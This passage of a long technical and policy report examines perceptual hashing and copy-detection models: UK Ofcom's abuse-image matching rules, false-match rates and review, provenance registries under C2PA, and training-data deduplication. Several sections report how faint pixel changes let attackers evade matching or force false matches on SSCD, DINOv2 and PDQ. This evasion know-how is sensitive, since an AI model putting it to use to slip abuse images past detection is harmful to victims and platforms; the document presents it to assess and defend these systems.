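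This rules out both evasion and forced collisions. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve, a common assumption in the field.

Boyle and colleagues built such functions for the Hamming distance between bit strings. Their simpler design selects many overlapping groups of positions, applies a cryptographic hash to the bits in each group, and checks how many of the results agree. If two 1,000-bit strings differ in 10 places, a random group of 20 positions has about an 82% chance of avoiding all of them, so most groups agree. If the strings differ in 200 places, the chance is about 1%. To hide this difference, an attacker would need different sets of bits with the same cryptographic hash, which nobody can feasibly find. This example assumes random groups, but the researchers choose theirs so that the method works for every pair of strings.

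This design gives no guarantee for pairs whose distance is near the threshold. Fleischhacker and Simkin (2021) removed this limitation in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More*, and Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021) did so using better-studied cryptographic assumptions in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) also uses these hashes in a method for marking AI-written text.

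Holmgren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, constructed hashes of nearly the shortest possible length. They proved that a hash which can tell whether two *n*-bit strings differ in at most *t* places needs more than log₂ C(*n*, *t*) bits, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* positions out of *n*. For strings of 10,000 bits, the hash needs about 800 bits to tolerate 100 differences and about 4,700 to tolerate 1,000, so it can compress less as the tolerance increases.

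All of this applies to bit strings, but platforms need to compare photographs. Holmgren and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to turn each object into a list of features, write a 1 or a 0 for each, and measure the Hamming distance between the lists. For images, a neural network might extract the features, and the proof covers only what happens after that step. If an attacker alters a photograph so that the network assigns it different bits, the robust hash will correctly classify the two strings as far apart, and the disguised copy will escape detection. Bhatia and Meng's repair of NeuralHash had the same limitation because it also started from the finished hash code.

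Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, extended the theory from bit strings to straight-line distance between lists of whole numbers. They point out that protecting comparisons of meaning would also require an embedding that attackers cannot fool, and they say they do not solve this larger problem.

An alternative is to compare pixels directly instead of features. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar, 2025) describes a hash that guarantees a match whenever the total change in pixel values, counted separately for increases and decreases, stays below a threshold. The hash has no comparable proof against forced collisions. Comparing one pair of 224 by 224 colour images took about 13 seconds on an Apple M3 processor, so checking one upload against a million listed images would take one such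 machine about 150 days.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two photographs look alike. To avoid all false matches among 9,459 test photographs, Asghar and colleagues had to set a threshold that let colour values rise by an average of about one level out of 255 and fall by about the same. That was too strict to catch some of the disguised copies they made. A modest change in brightness hardly affected how similar the pictures looked, but it moved the pixel values about five times further than the threshold allowed.

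## Ofcom's rules on matching abuse images in the United Kingdom

On 16 November 2026, Ofcom announced that it would recommend hash matching to more online services and for more kinds of content. It also wants some services to look for child abuse images that are not on any list, and to ban people who share abuse images. A false match could therefore have worse consequences for a user than before. A different kind of detector might still catch a disguised copy that gets past the hash function.

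### Which services should look for what

The rules come under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which requires providers to assess the risks on their services and take proportionate steps against them. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026), the minister for online safety, told Parliament that Ofcom's codes set out measures providers can take to meet those duties. Providers may choose other measures if they protect users well enough. The headline of the DCMS press release *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the requirement by saying that new laws "force" pornography sites to use the technology.

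In practice, a high-risk service would find it hard to refuse to use hash matching. Ofcom had serious concerns about two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, and dropped the matter after both deployed perceptual hash matching, according to *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* from SCL, a British society for technology law. Two services under investigation then redirected users to a third, Pixeldrain, which also adopted hash matching after Ofcom stepped in, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*.

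| Content | Services | Method | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known child abuse images | High-risk services, including small file hosts | Hash matching | In force since 2025 |
| Known child abuse images | A wider range, including pornography sites where users upload content | Hash matching | Expected February 2027 |
| Unlisted child abuse images | Large platforms, for publicly shared content | Other detection tools | Expected February 2027 |
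| Terrorism content | Services that Ofcom specifies | Hash matching | Expected February 2027 |
| Intimate images shared without consent | Services with a medium or high risk | Hash matching | Fast-tracked separately |

The new measures are not yet law. Either House of Parliament can object within 40 days. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, gives February 2027 as the likely date.

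Ofcom also dropped a proposal for automatic fraud detection. It told providers that it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting child abuse images. It will consult on other harms in spring 2027.

### Accuracy and human review

When Ofcom first proposed measures for detecting unlisted content, it gave providers criteria for judging a tool but set no concrete limits on its performance, according to technology lawyer Smith's *Ofcom's proactive technology measures* (2025). Smith doubts that such broad principles are clear enough to satisfy human rights law, which requires people to be able to foresee how a restriction on their speech will work.

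Minimum accuracy standards do exist for a separate power under section 121 of the Act, which lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find child abuse images, even in private messages. The standards came into force in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool has been accredited. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom, in its advice to the government, supported accreditation by audit and rejected compulsory independent testing. An audit can check whether a developer tested its software properly, but an independent test on real lists would be much more informative for PhotoDNA, whose advertised accuracy nobody has publicly verified.

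The UK government's press release says that hash matching lets a platform remove a matching image "without anyone having to see it first", which spares moderators from viewing abuse. But the government's *Explanatory memorandum* on intimate images says that the technology detects "identical images", which is true of cryptographic hashes but not of perceptual ones. Ofcom's draft guidance on intimate images refers to reviewing an "appropriate proportion" of matches, so a provider could check only some of them.

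The right proportion depends heavily on how common abuse images are on the service. Suppose a share π of uploads are copies of listed images, the system finds a share *r* of them, and a share *f* of all other uploads match by accident. The fraction of matches that are correct is then

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Steinebach found that PhotoDNA matches roughly 99% of ordinary copies (*r*), and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results imply that about one in 20,000 unlisted face photographs would wrongly match a list of a million codes (*f*). At these rates, about 95% of matches are correct if one upload in a thousand is a listed image, 66% if one in 10,000 is, and only 2% if one in a million is. The real percentages are probably higher, because the false match rate comes from comparing celebrity portraits with one another. The share of correct matches would still fall as listed images became rarer,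 which supports Ofcom's decision to begin with high-risk services. Human review will become more important as hash matching spreads to services with fewer abuse images.

### One image from match to appeal

If a family portrait happens to match a listed image, the platform's server finds the match and may remove the photograph at once. The harm at this point is small, because the platform can easily restore the post.

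A moderator who looks at the photograph should catch the mistake, as with most forced collisions, but the user has still lost some privacy, particularly if the picture came from private storage. If the provider reviews only a sample of its matches, or none, the error continues to the next stage.

Since April 2026, services have had to report child sexual exploitation and abuse content to the National Crime Agency, a UK police body, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom tightens online safety enforcement across major platforms*. If a service reports a family portrait because of a false match, an officer who opens the file can see the mistake, but the police already have the user's name in connection with child abuse. This is a real risk because some companies using PhotoDNA have, according to Farid, reported matches without looking at them.

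Martin reports that the new rules also require platforms that host users' content to permanently ban adults whom they discover sharing child abuse images or grooming children. A platform that acts on a single match lacks the protection of Apple's planned 30-match threshold and depends much more on its reviewers. Removing an image before anyone has looked at it poses little risk to the user, but the platform should not ban or report the user until someone has looked at the image.

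Ofcom's rules will exempt victims from the bans, and potentially people who promptly report unwanted images, because somebody might send abuse images to harass the recipient. Sending genuine abuse images is a more practical way to get someone banned than forcing a hash collision, since a moderator would confirm the match, and better hash functions would not prevent it.

Finally, the Act requires providers to have a complaints procedure for people who think a removal or ban was wrong. Meta reported an error rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel. If that is the share of its enforcement decisions that it later reversed, Meta acknowledged 1,200 mistakes for every million decisions.

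That is a low rate, but it leaves out people who never appealed and people whose appeals Meta wrongly rejected. It also does not measure how often the hash function was wrong, because Meta's reviewers may have dismissed many false matches before anyone lost an account. To judge the matching separately, outsiders would need the number of matches before review and the share that reviewers rejected.

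### Detecting images that are not on a list

The new code on unlisted images calls for a different technology. Software has to recognise a new abuse image from what the picture shows, usually with a neural network trained to classify images.

Adding a classifier could partly make up for hash matching's weakness against evasion. Hash matching treats a disguised copy of a known image as new, but people can still see the abuse in it, and a classifier may recognise it too. Attackers can also fool classifiers, as NIST's survey of such attacks shows, but a disguise that defeats PhotoDNA will not necessarily defeat a separate classifier. None of the attack studies tested the two together, so how much protection the combination would give is not yet known. The classifier check would also apply only to publicly shared content on large platforms, so it would not cover a disguised copy on a small file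 host.

Under the new duty, a classifier may also mistake a parent's innocent picture of a child for an illegal one, an error that hash matching largely avoids.

In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him, according to a 2022 article by Kashmir Hill in *The New York Times*. The police investigated and found he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, which had held years of his emails and photographs.

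This case shows the limits of human review and appeals. Google's procedure included a human check, but a reviewer cannot always tell a medical photograph from an abusive one without knowing why somebody took it. The case did not involve a hash collision, so it is not evidence of how often PhotoDNA makes mistakes. Accidental and forced collisions are easier to correct because the picture is usually obviously harmless. As platforms start to look for unlisted images, reviewers will have to make more of the difficult decisions, and whoever decides appeals will need to consider evidence from outside the picture, such as a doctor's message or a police decision.

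### The case for matching

Child-protection organisations can cite hash matching's long record of use. In the government's press release, Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls it "tried and trusted". She calls its spread to more platforms "a lifeline" for victims, who would otherwise know that people were still sharing pictures of their abuse. A platform can find every ordinary copy of such a picture when somebody uploads it, without waiting for a user to report it.

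Research commissioned by Ofcom found that perpetrators widely use mainstream social media, search engines and pornography sites to access abuse images, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Online platforms must improve CSAM protections, UK online safety regulator says*. The research also found that exposure often begins at a young age and can happen without a deliberate search. Removing known images from these services could protect people who would otherwise come across them by accident, even if determined offenders find them elsewhere.

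The redirection of users to Pixeldrain supports the argument for wide coverage, because if only some file hosts check uploads, people can move their collections to one that does not. Swirsky similarly says that more sites should use the technology. Ray-Hill (2024), in *IWF welcomes Ofcom duties, but warns more needed*, had also welcomed the original requirement to scan for known images but said the first rules were not ambitious enough.

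Supporters can also argue that review procedures make the errors manageable. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results for portraits suggest that Facebook could have 50,000 accidental matches a day. If a reviewer needed ten seconds to dismiss each one, the work would take about 139 hours a day, or 17 people working eight-hour days. That is a small expense for a company of Facebook's size, and the number of false matches may well be lower.

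Review would become unaffordable if an operator loosened the threshold to catch disguised copies. Jain and colleagues estimated that one of PDQ's looser thresholds would produce 130 million wrong flags a day, and reviewing them at the same speed would take about 45,000 people.

Most services covered by the new rules can match images on servers, where Ofcom judged in 2022 that operators can often detect and respond to attacks. A company can keep its threshold secret, notice an account that uploads many variations of one picture, and change its system without waiting for users to update their phones. These measures help, but they do little against somebody who tests altered images on a private copy of the hash function before uploading anything.

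### Scale, context and encryption

Critics object to the system's breadth as well as its accuracy. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026) lists their complaints, which include a design that removes too much lawful content, harm to privacy, and a chilling effect on small, low-risk forums. A small forum cannot spread the cost of reviewers and appeals across as many users as a large platform can. If it relies on an outside matching service, it may have to trust error rates it cannot check.

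Smith also argues, in the passage reprinted in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, that automated tools will always lack context because they have access to little beyond the user's post. This objection is weak for known child abuse images, which are illegal to share in almost any setting, but much stronger for terrorism content. A terrorist group's video may appear as propaganda on one account and as evidence in a researcher's archive on another. Both copies have the same hash, so even a perfect match cannot establish whether the post is illegal. Intimate images raise a similar problem because the picture alone may not show whether the person in it consented to its publication. A platform needs a reliable list and a way to hear from the people involved, neither of which a better hash function would provide.

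Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital-rights organisation, pointed out that Ofcom's proposals would affect file-storage and file-sharing services with a high risk of abuse images. People use these services to back up personal files as well as to publish them, so a false match could lead a stranger to open a photograph its owner meant to keep private.

Encrypted services are the hardest case because matching on a server cannot work there. Ofcom told campaigners for client-side scanning that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", so its new codes do not require the kind of system Apple designed. Martin notes that Ofcom left the question to Section 121, which could still allow it to order the use of accredited software on private messages.

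For encrypted group chats, Ofcom instead lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description, or coded terms backed by a British police report. Ofcom acknowledges that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". This approach avoids reading the messages, but a mistake about one picture could affect every member of the group, including people who did not choose it. Swirsky welcomes the use of such information. Privacy campaigners may reasonably worry that it treats people as suspects because of the group they belong to.

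Ofcom's rules address part of the security objection. They do not apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but high costs or the need to redesign a product do not excuse a provider on their own. The dispute is therefore about what counts as a material compromise, and in particular whether client-side scanning does.

### How many offenders alter their images?

The two sides could agree on every laboratory result and still disagree about the value of hash matching, because it depends on how many people disguise their images. If a share *a* of the copies on a service have been deliberately altered and all of those escape, a function that finds 99% of ordinary copies will find

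0.99 × (1 − *a*)

of the total. With 5% of copies altered, it finds 94%. With half of them altered, it finds just under 50%. The first result would justify calling the technology a success despite the attacks, and the second would mean that the most widely used safeguard misses every other image.

None of the attack studies measured this share. Platforms cannot learn it from their own match counts, because those counts omit copies that evade the system. The large number of reports from companies shows that many people share images without an effective disguise, but not how many others disguise them. The nearest field evidence in this literature is about fraudulent websites. Apruzzese and colleagues found deliberate disguises in about 2% of the web pages that a fraud detector was uncertain about, but people who run such sites have different skills and motives from people who share abuse images.

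Police and child-protection organisations are better placed to find out. They could take abuse images found through user reports, undercover work or seized devices, identify copies of listed images by eye, and count how many the hash function misses. They would then need to separate deliberate changes from ordinary cropping and recompression. Because the sample would not come from hash matching, it would include copies the platforms had overlooked.

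The share may also change. Someone who shares images on a service that does not check them has no reason to disguise them. Once more services match hashes and permanently ban those they catch, offenders will have a stronger incentive to learn how to disguise images. A measurement from before 2027 could therefore make the technology look more effective than it will be under the new rules. This is a reason to repeat the count, and it partly supports Ofcom's decision to add a second kind of detection before evasion becomes common.

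### Voluntary and compulsory scanning in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, forbids governments from imposing general monitoring obligations on platforms, and Smith sees Ofcom's measures as a further step away from that approach. Platforms in the EU may still check public posts voluntarily, and many do.

In the EU, private messages come under separate confidentiality rules. From 2021, a temporary exemption let messaging companies scan voluntarily for child abuse images. It has since lapsed, according to a policy page listed with the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, and the IWF wants it restored. Without it, companies may lack a clear legal basis for scanning private messages, which some had done for years.

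The European Commission proposed a permanent law in 2022 that would allow authorities to order services to search for abuse images. Lawmakers were still negotiating it in September 2026, when the IWF launched a petition urging them to pass a strong version. A company that scans voluntarily can stop if its tool flags too many innocent people, but a company under such an order may have to continue until a regulator or court accepts that the tool is not good enough.

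## Copy-detection models in registries of image origin

Unlike the lists described so far, which hold pictures that platforms want to remove, a registry of image origin holds pictures that their makers want people to recognise. A match brings up a signed record of where the picture came from, so an attacker who forces a collision can make a fake picture appear to have a trustworthy origin.

### Finding a lost record

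The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record, called a manifest, to an image. The manifest can include who made the image, which camera or AI system they used, and how it was edited. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Awan and Collomosse, 2026) lists Leica, Nikon and Canon cameras, Google's Pixel phones, ChatGPT, Gemini and Photoshop among the products that write these manifests.

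A cryptographic hash links the manifest to the exact bytes of the file. Saving the picture again changes those bytes, so the hash no longer matches, and many social media sites strip out the manifest. C2PA therefore allows looser links, which it calls soft bindings. A soft binding can be an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels that carries an identifier, or it can be a perceptual hash or embedding of the picture. When a picture has lost its manifest, a registry computes the picture's embedding, finds the closest stored embedding, and returns that entry's manifest if the similarity passes the matching threshold.

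A watermark must be added before an image is published, but an embedding can also be computed for images already in an archive. Both have become more relevant under European law, which since 2 December 2026 has required even providers of older generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that the law does not specify a technique or set an accuracy threshold.

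### How a copy-detection model learns what to ignore

Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues at Meta built SSCD, a widely tested copy-detection model. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022), they count two pictures as copies only if both come from the same original image, so two separate photographs of the same cat are not copies, however alike they look.

The training needs no human labels. A program takes a batch of 4,096 images, makes two edited versions of each, and adjusts the network so that the two versions get similar embeddings. For a version *i* and its partner *j*, the network tries to minimise

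−log( e^(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ (*k* ≠ *i*) e^(*s*ᵢₖ/τ) )

Here *s* is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant of 0.05 (not the matching threshold), and the sum runs over all the other versions in the batch. If the partner has a similarity of 0.8 and the only unrelated image has a similarity of 0.5, the fraction is 99.8% and the penalty is about 0.002. If the unrelated image's similarity is 0.75 instead, the fraction drops to 73% and the penalty rises to 0.31. Training lowers the penalty by making partners more similar to each other and less similar to everything else.

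SSCD adds a further term that spreads the embeddings out:

−(1/*N*) Σ log(distance from *i* to the nearest different image)

A nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.1 adds 2.3 to this sum, and one at 0.5 adds 0.7, so the term pushes hardest on images that are too close together. Adding the term raised the model's copy-detection score from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100. In a related experiment, it made a network worse at sorting images by subject.

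That loss is expected because the two tasks need different embeddings. A network that sorts images by subject should place all cats close together, while a copy-detection model should keep two different cats far apart. DINOv2 is a general-purpose model whose embeddings mainly reflect what a picture shows, so it might mistake two separate photographs of the same object for copies. Pizzi and colleagues warn that SSCD can make this mistake too, for example with photographs of a landmark.

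### Results on a registry of 98,985 images

In a benchmark published in October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 ways of matching images. They work for a company that develops provenance software, but they did not develop any of the methods. Their registry held 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings. They applied 35 kinds of edit to 2,000 of these photographs and counted how often each method found the right original.

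Each threshold was set to allow one false match in ten million comparisons, or about one for every hundred lookups of unregistered pictures. To keep the same rate per lookup, a registry of ten million images would need a false-match rate of one in a billion comparisons, and the benchmark was too small to measure a rate that low.

The winning model from the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge, a copy-detection contest, found 75.5% of the edited images. SSCD found 71.2%, the larger of two DINOv2 models 65.0%, and PDQ 49.5%. Nearly all the methods could match recompressed and resized images, so the differences came mostly from heavier edits. The developers of the top two models trained them on data licensed only for non-commercial research, so DINOv2 was the best model that a company could use as released.

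SSCD's lead over DINOv2 depends on how near-copies were removed from the registry. Product catalogues contain many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones. Before scoring, the researchers removed 6,015 images that at least one of PDQ, SSCD and DINOv2 rated as copies of others. This removed some of the pairs that those same methods would have confused, which may have raised their scores. When at least two of the three had to agree before an image was removed, SSCD found only 51.2% of the edited images and DINOv2 found 53.7%. The contest winner still led with 66.5%. With no images removed, no method found more than 24%, because the threshold had to be strict enough to keep near-copies apart.

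DINOv2 rarely matched a different photograph of a registered product to the registered image, although one might expect it to. At a slightly looser threshold, it did so 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for SSCD. Recoloured or rearranged versions of the same photograph were much harder to distinguish, and SSCD matched 139 of 216 such queries to the registered image. These matches are correct if the registry is meant to identify the artwork, but wrong if each version has its own record.

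### Forcing a match with faint changes

Kazempourradi and colleagues then attacked the models with full knowledge of how they worked, using 100 images in each test. A forced collision counted only if the chosen target became the top match in the whole registry and passed the threshold. For this test they allowed one false match in a million comparisons, so the success rates are upper limits for the stricter threshold.

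When the attacker could change each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255, 87% of unrelated images matched their target under the contest winner and 60% under SSCD. At 8 levels, the rates rose to 100% and 97%. The test used only 100 images, so the true rate for SSCD at 4 levels could plausibly be between 50% and 70%, but the results at 8 levels leave little doubt that the attack works.

PDQ was much more resistant, and only 6% of attempts forced a match at 16 levels. Prokos and colleagues had forced a match on PDQ every time, but with changes that averaged more than 100 levels. An attacker can therefore force a match on a copy-detection model with a faint change, but usually has to damage the picture obviously to force one on PDQ.

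Evasion was even easier. Changes of at most 2 levels, which people cannot see, hid every test image from SSCD, the contest winner and DINOv2. Changes within the same limit hid 22% of images from PDQ, and changes of up to 8 levels hid 97%.

The researchers also altered images to fool three models at once and tested whether the same images fooled other models. At 8 levels, 10% of the images evaded the contest winner and none evaded PDQ. The images did evade SSCD, but it was one of the three models used to prepare them, so this result does not show what an attacker without access to SSCD could do. Keeping a model secret might help a registry, but SSCD and DINOv2 are already public.

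An attacker can also find a target more easily in a provenance registry than in a list of abuse images. Child-protection organisations guard their lists, whereas a provenance registry mostly covers published pictures, and under C2PA's design anyone can read the hash or embedding in the manifest. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) describes a similar problem for watermarks that anyone can check. If the watermark relies on an image embedding, an attacker with access to the embedding model can forge it by giving two different images similar embeddings.

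### Does tolerance of edits make a model easy to steer?

Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute their result to smoothness. In the models that tolerate edits best, similarity changes gradually as the pixels change, which also helps an attacker steer it.

This can sound contradictory. If a model hardly responded to any small change, nobody could force a match by changing each value by 4 levels. But a model can tolerate most small changes and still respond strongly to a few carefully chosen ones. Suppose an image has *n* colour values, and changing any one of them by a level shifts the similarity by *g*, up or down. If every value changes by ε levels in a random direction, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical total is

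ε*g*√*n*

If an attacker chooses the directions so that all the shifts add up, the total is

ε*gn*

The chosen change has √*n* times the effect of the random one, where *n* is the number of values in the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 390. Smoothness helps the attacker because the effect of each value stays predictable as the image changes.

This explains why the attack works, but not why some models resisted it much better than others:

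| Method | Original ranked first among edited queries | Forced matches |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 91.9% | 100% at 8 levels |
| SSCD | 92.9% | 97% at 8 levels |
| DINOv2, smaller model | 87.7% | 36% at 8 levels |
| OpenCLIP | 86.4% | 5% at 8 levels |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 6% at 16 levels |

OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, ranked the original first almost as often as DINOv2 but was far harder to fool. The matching threshold may be part of the reason. OpenCLIP ranked the original first for 86.4% of the edited images, but it found only 35.6% of them when the threshold was set to allow one false match in ten million comparisons. That threshold must therefore require a very close match, which an attacker has to achieve too. SSCD's training spreads unrelated images apart, so its threshold can be looser, which makes it easier for an attacker to reach.

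On this reading, the trade-off comes partly from where the registry can set its threshold, not only from smoothness. Comparing the five methods cannot show whether this is right, because they differ in many other ways. A better test would vary how much one model tolerates edits and keep everything else the same.

DualShield, the defence studied by Sun and colleagues, made SSCD harder to attack but much worse at recognising cropped and rotated copies. This is some evidence of a trade-off between resistance to attack and tolerance of such edits. DINOHash and CertPHash lost far less of their tolerance under the same defence, so the size of the trade-off depends on the model.

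### Why SSCD rejected transplanted watermarks

SSCD made no mistakes in an August 2026 study by Awan and Collomosse, a result that seems at first to contradict the benchmark. The study examined a system that uses the identifier in a picture's watermark to find a manifest, then compares the picture's embedding with the one stored for that manifest. The comparison is meant to catch people who copy a watermark from one picture onto another.

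The researchers put watermark identifiers from other pictures onto 1,000 photographs, making 2,000 false pairings. SSCD rejected all of them, and an earlier DINO model rejected 99.7%. SimProv, a model trained to identify individual photographs, rejected only 73.6%, and an ordinary image classifier rejected 20.9%.

This study included no pictures altered to fool the embedding. The pictures in each false pairing were unrelated and looked different, so SSCD only had to tell them apart, which it is trained to do. In the October benchmark, attackers altered pictures so that the model would score them as similar to a target. Even a perfect result in this study would not show that SSCD can withstand such attacks.

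The number of comparisons also differed, because Awan and Collomosse compared each picture with only one candidate. An error rate of one in a thousand could go unnoticed in 2,000 such comparisons but would produce about 100 false matches in a search of 98,985 images.

Awan and Collomosse recognise the danger of images designed to pass the check. They propose keeping the stored embedding secret and using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that another embedding is close to it. In their tests, producing a proof for SSCD took about six seconds and checking it took a fraction of a second. The protection is limited if the model is public, because anyone who has the original picture can compute its embedding.

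Hiding embeddings also protects pictures that are not public. Kazempourradi and colleagues trained a network to turn embeddings back into small pictures, then used these to search for the originals among 5,000 images. They identified the right image 1.7% of the time for DINOv2 and 0.9% for SSCD, against 0.02% by chance. When they scrambled DINOv2's embedding with a secret key and shortened it to 256 bits, a network trained with the wrong key did no better than chance. Searches using the shorter code found 51.9% of edited images, compared with 61.2% using the original embedding.

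Using a watermark as well helps recover lost records. On the same edited copies, the watermark led to the right record 62% of the time, the smaller DINOv2 model 61%, and at least one of the two 69%. But the watermark changes the picture slightly, and for 17.7% of images this stopped SSCD from matching the marked version to the unmarked original. A registry that uses both should store the embedding of the version it publishes.

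### When a picture gets somebody else's record

A false match attaches one picture's record to another picture. An AI-generated scene could appear with a news photographer's name and camera details, or a genuine photograph could appear with a record that labels it AI-generated. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), calls such cases reversal attacks because real pictures seem fake and fake ones seem real. Accidental collisions can do similar harm on a smaller scale, for example by crediting one seller's product photograph to another.

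The digital signature does not prevent this, because it shows only that nobody has changed the record, not that the record belongs to the picture on the screen. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), the C2PA specification describes soft bindings as vulnerable to collision attacks.

Evasion usually does less harm in a registry of image origin than in a search for abuse images. The disguised picture has no record, like the many pictures whose manifests social media sites have removed. Evasion matters more when the missing record would have shown that the picture was AI-generated.

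Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend treating a match as a possible record that somebody must confirm. Young and colleagues conclude that matching by perceptual hash is "not a viable path to high-confidence validation". They would keep it mainly for investigators who examine matches by hand, and advise services to show the public only results from more secure methods. Manual review costs more, partly because a registry may have to store a small version of each picture as well as its hash.

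A reviewer who sees both pictures should easily spot a forced collision between unrelated images. A genuine match can be harder to judge, because a picture may come from the registered original and still be misleading. Kazempourradi and colleagues replaced or altered part of each of 6,000 test pictures, and SSCD still ranked the original first for 97.9% of them. When the change covered 1% of the image, 99% also passed a slightly looser threshold. These matches are correct, but the authentic record of a news photograph could lend credibility to a version with a person removed. Comparing the picture with the stored original can often reveal the altered area, so a registry that shows only the record omits the evidence viewers most need.

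## Removing duplicates and abuse images from training data

SSCD also helps AI developers clean their training images. Developers want to remove extra copies and have to keep out abuse images. Whether a duplicate filter keeps an image can depend on the other images in the collection, and attackers can use this to learn what other people contributed.

### Why developers remove near-copies

A famous photograph or a standard legal notice may appear on thousands of web pages. A model trained on thousands of copies of an item is much more likely to memorise and reproduce it, which is a problem if the item is private or under copyright.

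Repeats also waste computation. SlimPajama is a public text collection of 627 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Its makers removed nearly identical documents from an earlier collection, which cut that collection's size by 49.6%, according to Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) in *The mosaic memory of large language models*.

Removing duplicates makes it harder to extract training text from a model. But More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2024) found in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* that attackers can still recover more of it by combining different prompts and several versions of the same model.

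### How MONET's developers removed copies

In May 2026, researchers at the company Jasper released MONET, a collection of captioned images for training image generators. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reduced 2.9 billion images, some of them AI-generated, to 103.8 million.

| Step | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Size and quality filters, and copies within each source | nearly 2.8 billion | 121.1 million |
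| Safety filters | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
| Perceptual hash, across sources | 1.9 million | 116.7 million |
| SSCD | 5.2 million | 111.5 million |
| Size, source and watermark filters | 7.6 million | 103.8 million |

The perceptual hash, pHash, works much like PDQ but produces only 64 bits. It finds recompressed and resized copies with little computation, and the developers had already used it to remove most of the 19.7 million copies they found within individual sources. It misses many copies with heavier edits, so the developers used SSCD for those.

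The developers computed an SSCD embedding for each remaining image and looked up its 64 nearest neighbours. This left at most 7.5 billion pairs to check, compared with about 6.8 quadrillion if every image were compared with every other. They treated two images as copies if their cosine similarity was at least 0.75. They then grouped matching pairs and kept one image from each group, chosen for its resolution and visual appeal score. Removing duplicates took 2–3% of the project's 175,000 GPU hours.

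SSCD's designers recommend a similarity threshold of 0.75 because 90% of matches at that level were correct on images from the 2021 copy-detection contest. If the same were true of MONET, about half a million of the 5.2 million images removed at this step would have been distinct pictures. The real number could be very different, since it depends on how many true copies a collection contains. Aubin and colleagues inspected sample pairs at different similarity levels and found that those above 0.75 were consistently near-copies, but they also publish some exceptions.

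### Distinct pictures that matched

One exception is a pair of bar charts made from the same template. They show unrelated data under different titles, yet SSCD gives them a similarity of 0.92. Two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations score 0.91. Aubin and colleagues regret losing such pairs, because they would help an image generator learn to draw text. Raising the threshold above 0.92 would keep these pairs but let many true copies through. The researchers suggest that a future filter could read the text in the pictures.

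The perceptual hash made different mistakes. It correctly put the bar charts 20 bits apart but gave nearly identical codes to unrelated objects on plain backgrounds. In one group, a shoe, an SD card and a picture of a pill, each centred on white, matched at a distance of one bit. If pHash codes were uniformly random, 118.6 million images would produce only about 0.025 accidental pairs that close on average. Pictures with similar layouts get codes from a small part of the possible range, as faces do with NeuralHash.

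All these false matches were accidental. Aubin and colleagues do not estimate how many distinct images the filter removed because of them, but most were probably pictures with standard layouts, such as charts, captioned portraits and product photographs.

### Near-copies that survive in text

A filter that removes only exact repeats misses text written from a template. Wikipedia's articles about French communes, for example, use almost the same wording, with only the name and a few facts changed. The filter keeps them all, and each one makes the model more likely to memorise the wording they share.

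Shilov and colleagues measured how much such "fuzzy duplicates" contribute to memorization. They added made-up passages of 100 tokens, along with altered copies, to the training text of four small language models, then tested how reliably they could tell that a model had seen the original passage. If ten altered copies had the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy would count as 0.6 of an exact copy.

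A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A copy with half of its tokens replaced still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Two copies with 10% of their tokens replaced therefore contribute more to memorisation than one exact copy.

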